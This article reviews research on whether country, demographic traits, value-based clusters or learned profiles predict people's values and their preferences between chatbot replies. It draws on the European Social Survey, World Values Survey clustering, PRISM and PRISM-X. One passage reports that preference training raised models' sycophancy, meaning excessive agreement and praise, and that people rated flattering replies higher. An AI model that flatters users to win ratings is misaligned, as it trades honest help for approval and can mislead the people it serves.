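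However, reweighting can't make up for groups that are nearly absent from the survey. If hardly any Greek respondents are Protestant, no weighting can show what Greece would look like with Sweden's share of Protestants. After reweighting, the largest remaining imbalances were in religious denomination, the trait with the widest gap. To keep a few people from dominating the results, the researchers capped the weights of the 4.6% of respondents whose estimated probability was below 1%. Israel's average depended on this choice. It was about 0.02 below the overall average before reweighting and close to it afterwards, but when the researchers excluded these respondents instead, it stayed near its original value.

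Income is another weak point, because the ESS records which tenth of their own country's income distribution people belong to. The method treats a Bulgarian and a Swede in the top tenth as equivalent, though the Swede is usually much richer. What the study attributes to country therefore still includes national wealth, along with history, schools, news media and the language of the questionnaire.

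### Predicting a person's score

In a second test, the researchers predicted each respondent's alignment score from country alone, from the fifteen traits alone, and from both. They fitted the predictions on nine-tenths of the respondents, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had been in the test group once. They then measured how much of the variation in scores each set of predictions explained.

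Country alone explained 27.8% of the variation for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.3% for Mistral Large, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Wightman and colleagues report that country explained at least about as much as all fifteen traits together. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7).

For Claude Opus 4.7, country and traits together explained 42.8% of the variation in people's scores. Country alone explained at most 22%, so the traits added at least 20 percentage points. In the earlier invented example about divorce, by contrast, country added nothing once religion was known. In Europe, a developer who knew only a user's country would miss about as much as one who knew only the user's traits. Even using both reduces the typical error in predicting one person's score by only about a quarter.

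The researchers also compared predictions that add up the effects of the traits with predictions that let a trait's effect depend on another trait or on country. The second kind did little better, which suggests that education, for example, shifts people's scores by similar amounts across Europe. Mistral Large was an exception. Country alone explained 7.3% and the traits supposedly no more than that, yet the two together explained at least 27.8%, which looks strange without such interactions.

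Missing data may have put the personal traits at a disadvantage in the comparison with country. Income was missing for 21% of respondents, time online for 22% and occupation for 12%, while country was known for everyone.

These percentages are not comparable with the shares Palikot and colleagues report for single questions, because each alignment score averages about 40 questions, and averaging tends to raise country's share.

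### General values and opinions on public issues

When the researchers repeated the test with only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country lost most of its advantage. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less than before, and much less than the fifteen traits did. Country remained far ahead only for Claude Opus 4.6.

The subject matter of the questions explains this result better than their smaller number. Individual quirks cancel out less with only 21 questions, but that should weaken the predictions from traits as well as those from country. By Schwartz's definition, which the social science institute GESIS quotes in its guide to the portraits, values "transcend specific situations". National politics has little to do with whether someone likes to help the people around them, but a lot to do with whether they think European unification has gone too far.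 Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions like the one on unification may mainly capture a country's political climate and media.

The portraits made up about half of the full set of questions, so country's advantage on the opinion questions alone is probably larger than the published comparison shows.

The result fits what Fischer and Schwartz found about people's own values, and both sides in the dispute over national culture can cite it. For a developer, the usefulness of country depends on the request. Knowing a user's country is more likely to help with a question about adoption by gay couples than with deciding how adventurous a holiday suggestion should be.

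The portrait results are less certain because the alignment formula uses people's raw answers. GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating before comparing people, to correct for response styles.

### Closeness to a model and disagreement between people

The alignment score records how far a person is from a model but not in which direction. This makes it a risky measure of how much people in different groups disagree. Suppose two countries of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model answers 5:

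| Country A | Country B | Share of variation in answers due to country | Share of variation in scores due to country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 1 | Everyone answers 9 | 100% | No variation to explain: everyone scores 0.6 |
| Everyone answers 5 | Half answer 1 and half answer 9 | 0% | 100%: A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6 |

In the first row, the two countries disagree completely, but the scores don't reflect this. In the second row, their average answers are identical, but B appears far from the model because its people disagree with one another.

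In the study, country explained 7.3% of the variation in scores with one model and 27.8% with another, even though the respondents and their answers were the same. Neither figure measures the share of Europeans' disagreement that lies between countries, because that share doesn't depend on a model.

The problem is smaller when a model's answer is at the end of the scale. If it answers 10, nobody can answer higher, so the score is the person's answer in another form. The problem is worst for a model that answers in the middle, since the score then measures how extreme people's answers are. Respondents who gave more extreme answers did have distinctly lower scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. The researchers therefore calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Groups differed in how close they were to this model, but not in a way that could explain the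 main results.

*Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001), by Jeffrey Edwards, describes the same problem in research on people at work. Some researchers subtracted what people expected of a job from what they experienced, and concluded that met expectations make people satisfied. When other researchers kept the two measures separate, they found that satisfaction depended on the experience, regardless of what people had expected. Edwards recommends analyzing the original measures instead of the difference between them. That would be easy with the ESS, because each model has one fixed answer per question, so closeness to it varies only with the respondents' answers. Researchers could use country and the same traits to predict those answers directly.

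The alignment score also doesn't show why a model is close to someone. A Swede may score highly because the model's answers are distinctivelySwedish, or because both the Swede and the model are near the European average. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* recommends separating how closely someone resembles the average person from how far two people share what is distinctive about them.

If a developer instead wants to know whether a model's stated opinions are further from some users' opinions than from others', the score is the right measure because it gives that distance. Here there is strong evidence that Swedes and Bulgarians are not treated equally.

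### Other prompts and other countries

How researchers prompt a model and collect its answers can considerably change its measured distance from people. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, had already compared models with European Social Survey respondents and found cultural, age and gender biases, but also that the prompt fundamentally affected the models' answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured the average squared distance between survey answers, which was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. When one small Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, it was fairly close to Americans, at 0.022. When it reasoned first but he took only its most probable output, the distance was 0.188, more than twice that between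 Germans and Iranians.

Wightman and colleagues sampled the models' answers in 20 attempts, then redrew answers at random from those attempts to see how the results changed. The absolute scores shifted, but the differences between groups were stable. The researchers didn't vary the wording of the prompts, so another wording might change the groups' order.

They also prompted only in English, while respondents answered in their own languages. Translating the questions would probably not have removed the gaps between countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan in every prompt language. They describe the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli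 (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language, but the variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries.

Europe covers only a small part of the world's range of wealth, religion and politics. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, offer the nearest comparison on a wider scale, using World Values Survey data from 59 countries. They too found that models were closer to people in richer countries, although they told the models whom to imitate. More usefully, they also compared people's actual answers. They took pairs of groups that differed in only one trait, such as young Ethiopian women and young Ethiopian men, and measured how differently the two groups' answers were distributed (0 means identically):

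| Trait that differs | Average difference in answers |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

This comparison avoids the problem of direction because no model is involved, but some of the groups were probably tiny. In a sample prompt, young Ethiopians at one income level split 62.5% to 37.5% on one question and were unanimous on two others, which is consistent with a group of eight people splitting five to three on the first. Chance differences between groups that small inflate all five figures, so country's real lead may be proportionally larger than the table suggests. But Jian and colleagues tested the other traits one at a time, whereas the European study combined fifteen. Jian and colleagues also left out religion, which had the widest gap of any personal trait in Europe.

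## Groups formed from people's own answers

A developer who sorts people by country or religion picks the trait first and then finds out how much the groups disagree. The developer can instead collect people's answers, group those who answered alike, and then look at who is in each group. The groups might be religious and secular people, or they might not match any trait in the survey.

*Endogenous Partitions*, by Desmet and colleagues, divided the people of each of 81 countries into groups by their own answers, then compared these with groupings by religion, party and other traits. The religious and secular groups of Americans described earlier come from this study.

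### How the groups are formed

The method assumes that people prefer the company of those who share their values. A person's antagonism toward a group is the average squared distance between that person's answers and those of its members. A division is stable if nobody could reduce their antagonism by switching groups. Many stable divisions can exist, so the researchers look for the one with the least antagonism overall. For each country, they take four steps:

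1. They select questions about values whose answers have a natural order, drop those that fewer than 30% of respondents answered, and rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1. This leaves 193 questions in an average country.
2. They use principal component analysis to reduce the questions to a few dimensions, two for the main results. Otherwise, questions that people tend to answer alike, such as those on belief in heaven and in hell, would count almost twice.
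3. An algorithm called k-means places two centers at random, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats this until nobody changes groups.
4. Because the result can depend on where the centers start, they run the algorithm 1,000 times and keep the division with the least antagonism.

They then calculate how much closer people are to members of their own group than to people in general:

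reduction = (average distance in the whole population − average distance within groups) / average distance in the whole population

This reduction equals the fraction of the variance that lies between groups, which is what FST measures. If two people from a group with average m give answers x and y, the difference between them is (x − m) − (y − m). Squaring it gives the squares of the two brackets minus twice their product. Over all pairs, the product averages to zero and each square averages to the group's variance, so the average squared distance between members is twice the variance. The same holds for the whole population, so the factor of two cancels. With several dimensions, the variances add up.

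The algorithm therefore looks for the division with the largest between-group share. As a check, Desmet and colleagues pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and had the algorithm sort them into three groups. One group contained 96.5% of the Chinese, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. When countries differ this much, grouping people by their answers comes close to grouping them by country.

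### Answers compared with religion, party and gender

The table shows averages for the latest wave. Country is missing because the researchers divided each country separately.

| People grouped by | Reduction in distance | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers (two clusters) | 41.5% | 0% |
| Religion | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Political party | 9.0% | 57.5% |
| Income | 4.4% | 65.9% |
| Ethnicity | 3.4% | 67.9% |
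| Gender | 1.3% | 71.4% |

In an earlier draft, Desmet and colleagues also tried two education groups, which reduced the distance by 3.0%.

Opportunity cost is the extra distance that people put up with when a society groups them by a trait instead of by their answers:

opportunity cost = (distance within trait groups − distance within clusters) / distance within clusters

For example, if the average distance between two Americans is 100, grouping them by party reduces it by 14.66%, to 85.34, and grouping them by their answers reduces it by 41.10%, to 58.90. The opportunity cost of grouping by party is (85.34 − 58.90)/58.90, or 45%. This is below the 81-country average, which is consistent with the party sorting that Desmet and colleagues found.

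Opportunity cost can be misleading when comparing countries, because it depends on how well the clusters do as well as on the trait. Party reduces the distance slightly more in South Korea than in Brazil, yet its opportunity cost is 101% in South Korea and 57% in Brazil, because the Korean clusters are much better than the Brazilian ones. Even a trait that doesn't reduce the distance at all has a limited opportunity cost, which is 71% when clusters reduce the distance by 41.5%. The average figure for gender therefore means that grouping by gender is hardly better than not grouping people at all.

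In some countries, an ordinary label does nearly as well as the clusters. Grouping people by religion reduces the distance by 41.7% in South Korea, compared with 51.4% for the clusters. The two Korean clusters give similar answers on most other subjects, but the proportion of people with no religion differs by 75 percentage points between them. A developer could get most of the benefit there by asking one question about religion. In Nigeria, grouping by ethnicity reduces the distance by 22.5%, out of a possible 37.0%.

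### How much of the advantage is built in

Desmet and colleagues judge their clusters on the same answers they used to form them, which gives the clusters an advantage over traits such as gender and income. This is partly circular, like an ideology score that includes the answer it is meant to predict.

Grouping people can remove much of the variance in their answers even when they don't fall into natural groups. Suppose six people are evenly spaced on a scale, at positions 1 to 6. Splitting them into 1–3 and 4–6 removes 77% of the variance.

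Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give a formula for the best split of a single bell-shaped cloud of people:

between-group share = (2/π) × (variance along the longest dimension / total variance)

On one dimension, the share is 2/π, or 64%. It would be 75% if many people were spread evenly along a line. Desmet and colleagues found an average of 68.5% when they used only one dimension, so most countries' results could arise without any distinct groups. A few countries, including Thailand (85%) and South Korea (80%), have higher shares than either distribution would produce, which suggests that people there do form separate groups on the main dimension.

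For two dimensions, the formula requires the fraction of the variance that lies along the longer one. This fraction must be at least 50%, and it can't be much more than 61% on average, because then splitting people along that dimension alone would remove more than the reported 41.5%. Splitting a bell-shaped cloud with these proportions would remove between 32% and 39%. Most of the 41.5% could therefore come from cutting a continuous spread of opinion in two.

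Clustering can produce the same clusters every time even when the data contains no real groups. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) simulated 2,000 people with six correlated traits and no subgroups. K-means split them into the same two halves every time, from different random starting points. The low silhouette score was a better sign that the halves were not real groups. This score measures how well separated clusters are, with a maximum of 1, and was about 0.26 for this data and 0.82 for simulated data with five real groups.

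An artificial boundary can still be useful. People on the same side of it are more alike on average, and a developer who can offer only two styles of answer has to divide people somewhere. But many people will be close to the boundary. If a bell curve is cut in the middle, 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the cut, and they may have more in common with people just across it than with most of their own group.

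The clusters are at a disadvantage in this comparison because there are only two of them, compared with ten income groups and as many party groups as respondents name. Five clusters would reduce the distance by 76%. But where the survey didn't ask about ethnicity or religion, the researchers put everyone in a single group, which gives a reduction of zero and lowers the average for that trait. This is presumably why ethnicity scores zero in Germany.

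Assigning people to clusters also requires answers to nearly 200 questions, while grouping them by religion achieves its 13.4% with one. A fairer test would form the clusters from some of the questions, compare them with religion on the others, and limit the number of answers used for clustering.

### Disagreement inside the clusters

By the researchers' measure, which covers only the two main dimensions, the clusters account for only 41.5% of the variation, and the other 58.5% is between people in the same cluster. With 75 dimensions, which capture practically all the variation in answers, two clusters accounted for an average of 6.8%. By the earlier formula for two equal and opposite groups, giving each group its majority's answer suits 82% of people when the between-group share is 41.5%, but only 63% when it is 6.8%.

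Young and colleagues measured their clusters on the original answers instead of the combined dimensions, using 14 political and moral questions and 247 national samples from 105 countries. On a typical question, scored from 0 to 1, the average person was further from their own cluster's average (0.20) than the two clusters' averages were from each other (0.18).

Which people are grouped together also depends on the researchers' choices. In Ukraine, the larger cluster contained 86% of people when Desmet and colleagues used one dimension, 55% when they used two, and 89% when they used 75. Many Ukrainians must have switched clusters, although their answers hadn't changed. In the United States, adding a third cluster splits the religious majority, mostly by trust, political participation and church attendance, and leaves the secular minority largely intact.

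K-means also places everyone in a cluster, including people who don't fit any cluster well. Young and colleagues suggest trying algorithms that give people a probability of belonging to each cluster, or that leave some people unassigned. A developer would then need to decide what to offer anyone left unassigned.

### Learned clusters and value profiles in AI

AI researchers have run something closer to the fairer test. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several ways of describing a person to a language model, which then had to predict ratings that person had given to other items. The descriptions were:

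- demographic traits
- examples of the person's past ratings
- a value profile, which is a short text about the person's values that another model wrote after reading those past ratings
- one of two, four or eight shared profiles, chosen to fit the past ratings

The researchers trained the predicting model on half of the raters and tested it on the rest. They measured the information in a description by how much it reduced the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual rating. For example, this probability might be 50% with no information about the person, 60% with a value profile and 65% with the past ratings. The loss then falls by 0.18 with the profile and by 0.26 with the past ratings, so the profile keeps about 70% of the information in the ratings. The predictions may still not be very accurate, as in this example, even when a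 profile keeps most of the information.

Past ratings gave the best predictions on all four of the larger datasets, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographic traits generally added little, even in combination. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, where all the traits together predicted answers better than the profiles did because the traits included political affiliation. Combining profiles with demographic traits usually worked better than using profiles alone.

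The shared profiles are the closest counterpart to the clusters in the values surveys. Two were enough to keep 60% of the information in past ratings on DICES, the dataset of provocative conversations with a chatbot, and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight, the predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. Sorensen and colleagues also compared them with the best single trait in each dataset:

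| Dataset | Best single trait | Shared profiles that predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (toxicity) | Country | Two |
| Hate speech | Religiosity | Four |
| OpinionQA (American opinions) | Political ideology | Four |

On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm hadn't used their politics. On DICES, one profile described people with a high tolerance for offensive language and the other described people who were sensitive to potential harm. With four profiles instead of two, the DICES clusters drew almost evenly from every demographic group. Sorting DICES raters by age or country would therefore miss much of their disagreement, while sorting poll respondents by ideology would capture a lot of it.

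This is better evidence than the values surveys provide, because the predictions were tested on ratings that weren't used to build the profiles. But the past and predicted ratings came from the same task, so a profile of someone's tolerance for swearing may not help with a question about grief. DICES also had only 160 raters, half of them in the test group. The evidence is weakest for preferences between chatbot replies, which chatbot developers care about most. The dataset of those preferences had only about six ratings per person, and the results were too noisy for firm comparisons.

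Some systems learn several scoring functions from people's choices, without a written profile, and represent each user as a mixture of them. A user might be 80% like people who prefer brief answers and 20% like people who want every detail. Wu and Bodhwani warn that one of these functions can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or a real community. They recommend checking whether it reappears in new samples, works on new questions, and predicts better than simple traits or a few earlier answers. If researchers name a function, for example "traditional", they should check with people that the name fits.

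Other systems model each person separately, as the personalized fine-tuning in PRISM-X attempts to do with chatbot users. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. A developer could serve its existing users very well without knowing anything about people who don't use the product.

### The practical costs of grouping by answers

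A new user hasn't rated anything yet. On DICES, each profile used about 200 past ratings on average, far more than most people would provide before asking their first question. The developer could start with a general answer and learn from the user's reactions, but users who leave after one bad reply would never supply the data needed to improve later replies. Country or language is available immediately, so it may be a reasonable starting point even if ratings predict preferences better later.

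Clusters also lack a name that their members would recognize. Catholics can complain that a chatbot misrepresents Catholic teaching, and a church or association can speak for them. People in a cluster labeled "sensitive to potential harm" don't know that they belong to it, and nobody represents them. Written profiles partly solve this problem, because users could read and correct their own. In one test, Gemini correctly matched two profiles to two sets of predicted ratings in 80–96% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that changing the text of a profile changes the predictions in an understandable way.

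Sorensen and colleagues add an ethical argument for describing people by their values. People can reflect on their values and decide which ones they endorse, but they don't choose their country of birth. This argument is stronger for a profile that a user has written or approved than for one that a model has inferred from the user's ratings, since different values could explain the same ratings.

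Inferred profiles can also expose things people would rather keep private. The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced political ideology without using it as an input, so a developer can inadvertently sort users by politics without asking about it. Shared profiles reveal less about each person than individual ones, but membership in a nearly all-conservative cluster still suggests that a person is conservative.

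A developer also can't check for fairness using clusters alone. Suppose 90% of people in each of two clusters get a suitable answer. A religious minority making up 2% of each cluster could be getting suitable answers only 20% of the time, while everyone else gets them 91% of the time. K-means is unlikely to give such a small group its own cluster, because dividing the majority usually reduces the total distance to cluster centers more than separating a few people does. To find the problem, the developer would need to know some users' religion, even if it never used religion to choose their answers.

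## What predicts which chatbot answers people prefer

Someone who says in a survey that God is very important in her life may not care whether a chatbot's packing list mentions God. A developer therefore needs to know whether the divisions found in values surveys also appear when people choose between chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues tested this with replies that differed along the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which separate countries well in surveys.

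### Everyday requests in five countries

The test used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny wedding toast. Each prompt came with four replies. Three varied along one value dimension, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. On prompts about tradition, choosing the secular-rational reply counted as 1, the balanced one as 0.5 and the traditional one as 0. A person's score was the average of their choices.

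The scores had similar distributions in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions don't explain variation between countries on these prompts, and suggest this is because the prompts cover everyday, non-political subjects. A request for travel tips gives people few chances to act on their views about God or abortion. Country might still predict choices on a prompt about abortion.

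Americans picked the default reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. By the variance formula, country accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether people picked it. Some of the gap between countries may reflect less careful answering rather than taste, since someone who clicks at random among four replies picks the default only 25% of the time.

The main analysis excludes every choice of the default reply, which makes individual scores even noisier because a typical American participant has only five or six choices left, or about three per dimension. If people with three choices per dimension picked at random among the three remaining replies, about 14% of them would still land in each of the four value quadrants. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the countries resemble each other than that individuals within them have stable,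 opposing tastes. Random choices mostly cancel out over 3,000 people per country, so a national leaning toward traditional replies would still have shown up.

The same exclusion affects the study's best-known figure, that the English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Since models usually write the default kind of reply, leaving it out probably makes people look less satisfied with models than they are. Including it would make them look more satisfied than they are, because they would often have had two secular or two self-expression replies to choose from and only one of the opposite kind.

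Zhang and colleagues report these choices by country but not by age or politics. They also released a separate dataset, Community Alignment, that records both traits. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can use it to calculate between-group shares for actual choices. Many of these people would lack a left–right label. In Italy, 31% of annotators said they didn't think of themselves in those terms and another 18% preferred not to answer. The dataset also includes few older people, because annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call.

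### When all the candidate replies are alike

People can choose only among the replies that models have written, so a dataset can miss much of their disagreement about religious replies. Suppose that 80% of religious people and 20% of secular people would pick a religious reply over a secular one, and that the two groups are equal in size. Then 36% of the variation in choices on that comparison lies between the groups. Suppose also that each group splits evenly when both replies are secular, so that the share is zero. If 15% of the comparisons in a dataset offer a religious reply, the average share is about 5%. If 60% do, it is about 22%, even though people's preferences are the same. Grouping people by country, party or clusters based on their choices would lose just as much, because people never made the choices that would reveal the disagreement.

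Drawing several replies from one model doesn't ensure variety. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its replies began with "Of course!" When they asked for four replies representing diverse values, one presented slowing down as valuable in itself, and another suggested spending five minutes on the task. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

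To test whether more varied replies help a model learn, the researchers built three datasets from the same prompts. One had replies sampled independently from a single model, one had replies from 21 models, and one had deliberately varied replies from a single model. GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best fitted a given value. The researchers trained Llama models on those picks, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' replies with those of the original models. The table shows how often the trained version of the larger Llama model won when they used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model directly from the choices. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

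| Value the training aimed for | Independent replies, one model | Independent replies, 21 models | Deliberately varied replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Asking one model for variety had a much larger effect than adding twenty more models, which changed very little. The same automatic judge labeled the data and scored the results for all three datasets, so its errors can't easily explain the difference. The experiment shows that a model can learn these values when the data contains them, but no people took part in this test, so it doesn't show that the model would please traditional users. When a developer asks for "diverse values", the language model still determines which differences people see.

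### What people asked in PRISM

People wrote their own prompts for an earlier dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI system. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, and their ratings spread widely above and below the average of 54.

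Group membership had some influence on what people talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Of the links tested between conversation topics and other variables, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Yet people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the mix of people was at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. One cluster around "Does God exist?" contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People disagreed about the answers even when their prompts were practically identical.

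The ranking of models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and one small Llama model fell seven in Asia. These shifts are hard to interpret because the ten best models were nearly level, and the rankings changed considerably by chance when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants. About 600 participants came from the British and American samples, leaving only about 900 for the rest of the world.

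They also simulated what happens when a few people choose one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white Americans chose instead of 100 people from a representative sample, the population tended to do better on average but non-white people did worse, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

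No model suited everyone. The most popular model among Americans was the favorite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the other three more than half the time. Differences between groups could explain some of that disagreement, as could individual taste or the particular answers a model gave.

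### Training on one person's choices or on everyone's

Two years later, the PRISM-X experiment tested how much a developer gains by training a model on each person's own choices. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, and had each of them talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1, unmodified, in its small version with 8 billion parameters
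- the same model after training on the pooled PRISM choices of all participants
- the same model after training that also took account of who had made each choice
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions

The third model represents each person with ten learned "soft tokens", which are strings of numbers placed before the person's message. They are a weighted mixture of components shared by all users. People who choose alike can therefore end up with similar mixtures, although nobody has sorted them into groups. The training minimizes a combined error:

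error = α × (error with the person's own tokens) + (1 − α) × (error with generic tokens)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the individual counts. The generic tokens capture what users have in common, and the model relies on them for new users.

Participants chose a favorite from the four opening replies, continued the conversations, and then rated and ranked the models. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing that the training data didn't cover.

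| Model | Opening reply picked as favorite | Rating out of 100, compared with unmodified | Willingness to pay per week, compared with unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual choices | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's choices together produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Adding information about who made each choice raised ratings by only another 1.5 points out of 100. When participants named their favorite model after the full conversations, the difference in preference between the models trained with and without that information was too small to distinguish from chance.

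Some preferences were shared across groups. People preferred longer and more specific replies. Every additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds of its being chosen by about 1.6, and both trained models wrote longer replies than the unmodified one. People also preferred flattery. Training raised the models' sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy went with about 2 more points in the ratings, compared with nearly 5 for each extra point of specificity. A developer who satisfies the preference for flattery may not benefit users in the long run.

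But there are other explanations for the small gain from personalization. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can partly predict what people want from what they ask. If believers and non-believers write different prompts, it can learn to answer them differently without data on who they are. When the researchers controlled for reply length, the pooled model's advantage shrank more than the personalized model's, which suggests that the personalized model had learned something beyond a general taste for long answers.

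The training data may also have contained too little disagreement between replies. The replies came from the original PRISM dataset, the "21 models" dataset from which Zhang and colleagues could barely teach a model traditional or secular values. The typical PRISM participant had made only about 19 comparisons. From so few comparisons between such similar replies, a system could learn that someone likes detail, but it could hardly learn whether she would want her faith mentioned when she is grieving. A fair test of personalization on values would need deliberately varied replies, which PRISM-X didn't have.

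### Simulated users

Many researchers test personalization on simulated users because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions included the participant's demographic traits, description of their own values, and views on how an AI system should behave.

On the overall popularity of the four models, the simulated users came very close to the real ones, with correlations of 0.98 and above. They were much worse at predicting an individual's choice:

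| Who picked the participant's favorite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user, after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user, after reading the participant's real conversations | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings, compared with their own ranking | 69% |

The last row is a useful benchmark because people aren't perfectly consistent either. Even when given the real conversations, the simulation got only about a third of the way from chance to that benchmark.

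Simulated users gave conflicting results on whether personalized training was better than pooled training. Those who held their own conversations preferred the personalized model, as real people did by a small margin, but those who read transcripts of real people's conversations preferred the pooled model. Position also strongly influenced the simulated users' rankings. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for real people.

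The simulations also differed less from one another than the participants did. Real people brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, while the simulated users tended toward safer topics like remote work and universal basic income. A developer who used the simulations to compare ways of grouping people would probably underestimate disagreement on the subjects where groups differ most.

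### What a demographic label adds

The least successful model in PRISM-X had a description of the user in its instructions. For half of the participants, the description contained only demographic traits such as age, gender and employment, and the average rating was 52. For the other half, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier conversations and choices, and the average was 59. The unmodified model's average also works out at about 59, so the demographic description seems to have made the replies worse, while the fuller description made little difference. Shorter replies explain much of the drop in ratings, and Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and hadn't optimized the instructions.

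Earlier research on annotators suggests that such labels will predict little. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets of people's ratings of text, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. They used a regression to separate variation due to the text from variation due to the annotators' recorded traits, which in some datasets included attitudes and media habits as well as demographics. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The text explained far more, up to about 70%, and neither explained the rest. Two of the smallest figures for traits, 0.5% and 1.7%, came from volunteers in 87 countries, though the researchers knew little else about them.

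For comparison, Hu and Collier ran the same kind of analysis on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, where the traits explained 72%. This result is partly circular because the traits included political attitudes, but it shows that the method finds a strong relationship when there is one. A tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation than a choice between two candidates whom the parties have spent months defining.

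They next asked six large models to predict individual judgments, with and without a description of the annotator. On average, the descriptions modestly improved predictions on at least one measure in each of four datasets. GPT-4, the strongest model, did slightly worse with them on three datasets and better only at predicting how people perceive irony. In a separate test with survey questions, descriptions helped more when people's traits were more closely related to their answers. In those cases, the best models could capture 81% of the variation explained by a regression trained on real answers. So models can use demographic information when it is informative, but it is not informative for most judgments of text.

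Earlier attempts to build the labels into a model, rather than put them in the prompt, had mixed results. Some researchers reported success with group-level traits. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tried adding components for particular groups of annotators but ended up doubtful about the approach. According to Hu and Collier, they raised the problem of the ecological fallacy.

More recent research also mostly finds that a record of someone's choices is more informative than a label. The value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues tested usually predicted ratings better than demographic traits did, with political opinions as the exception. Labels can also work for some groups and not others. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes adapting four models to each of 13 demographic groups by three methods. How much this improved a model's match with the group's opinions varied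 systematically by group, so a developer can't assume that a procedure that works for one group will work for another. Wu and Bodhwani consider explicit traits best suited to defining a population and checking how a model treats it, and warn against assuming that each group has a single viewpoint.

### Giving a model the group's own ratings

A developer can also show a model how members of a group rated replies to similar requests, instead of relying on what the model associates with the group's name. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) did this for four groups of Americans defined by both party and religious attendance. Grouping by party alone would have combined, for example, churchgoing Democrats with those who seldom attend.

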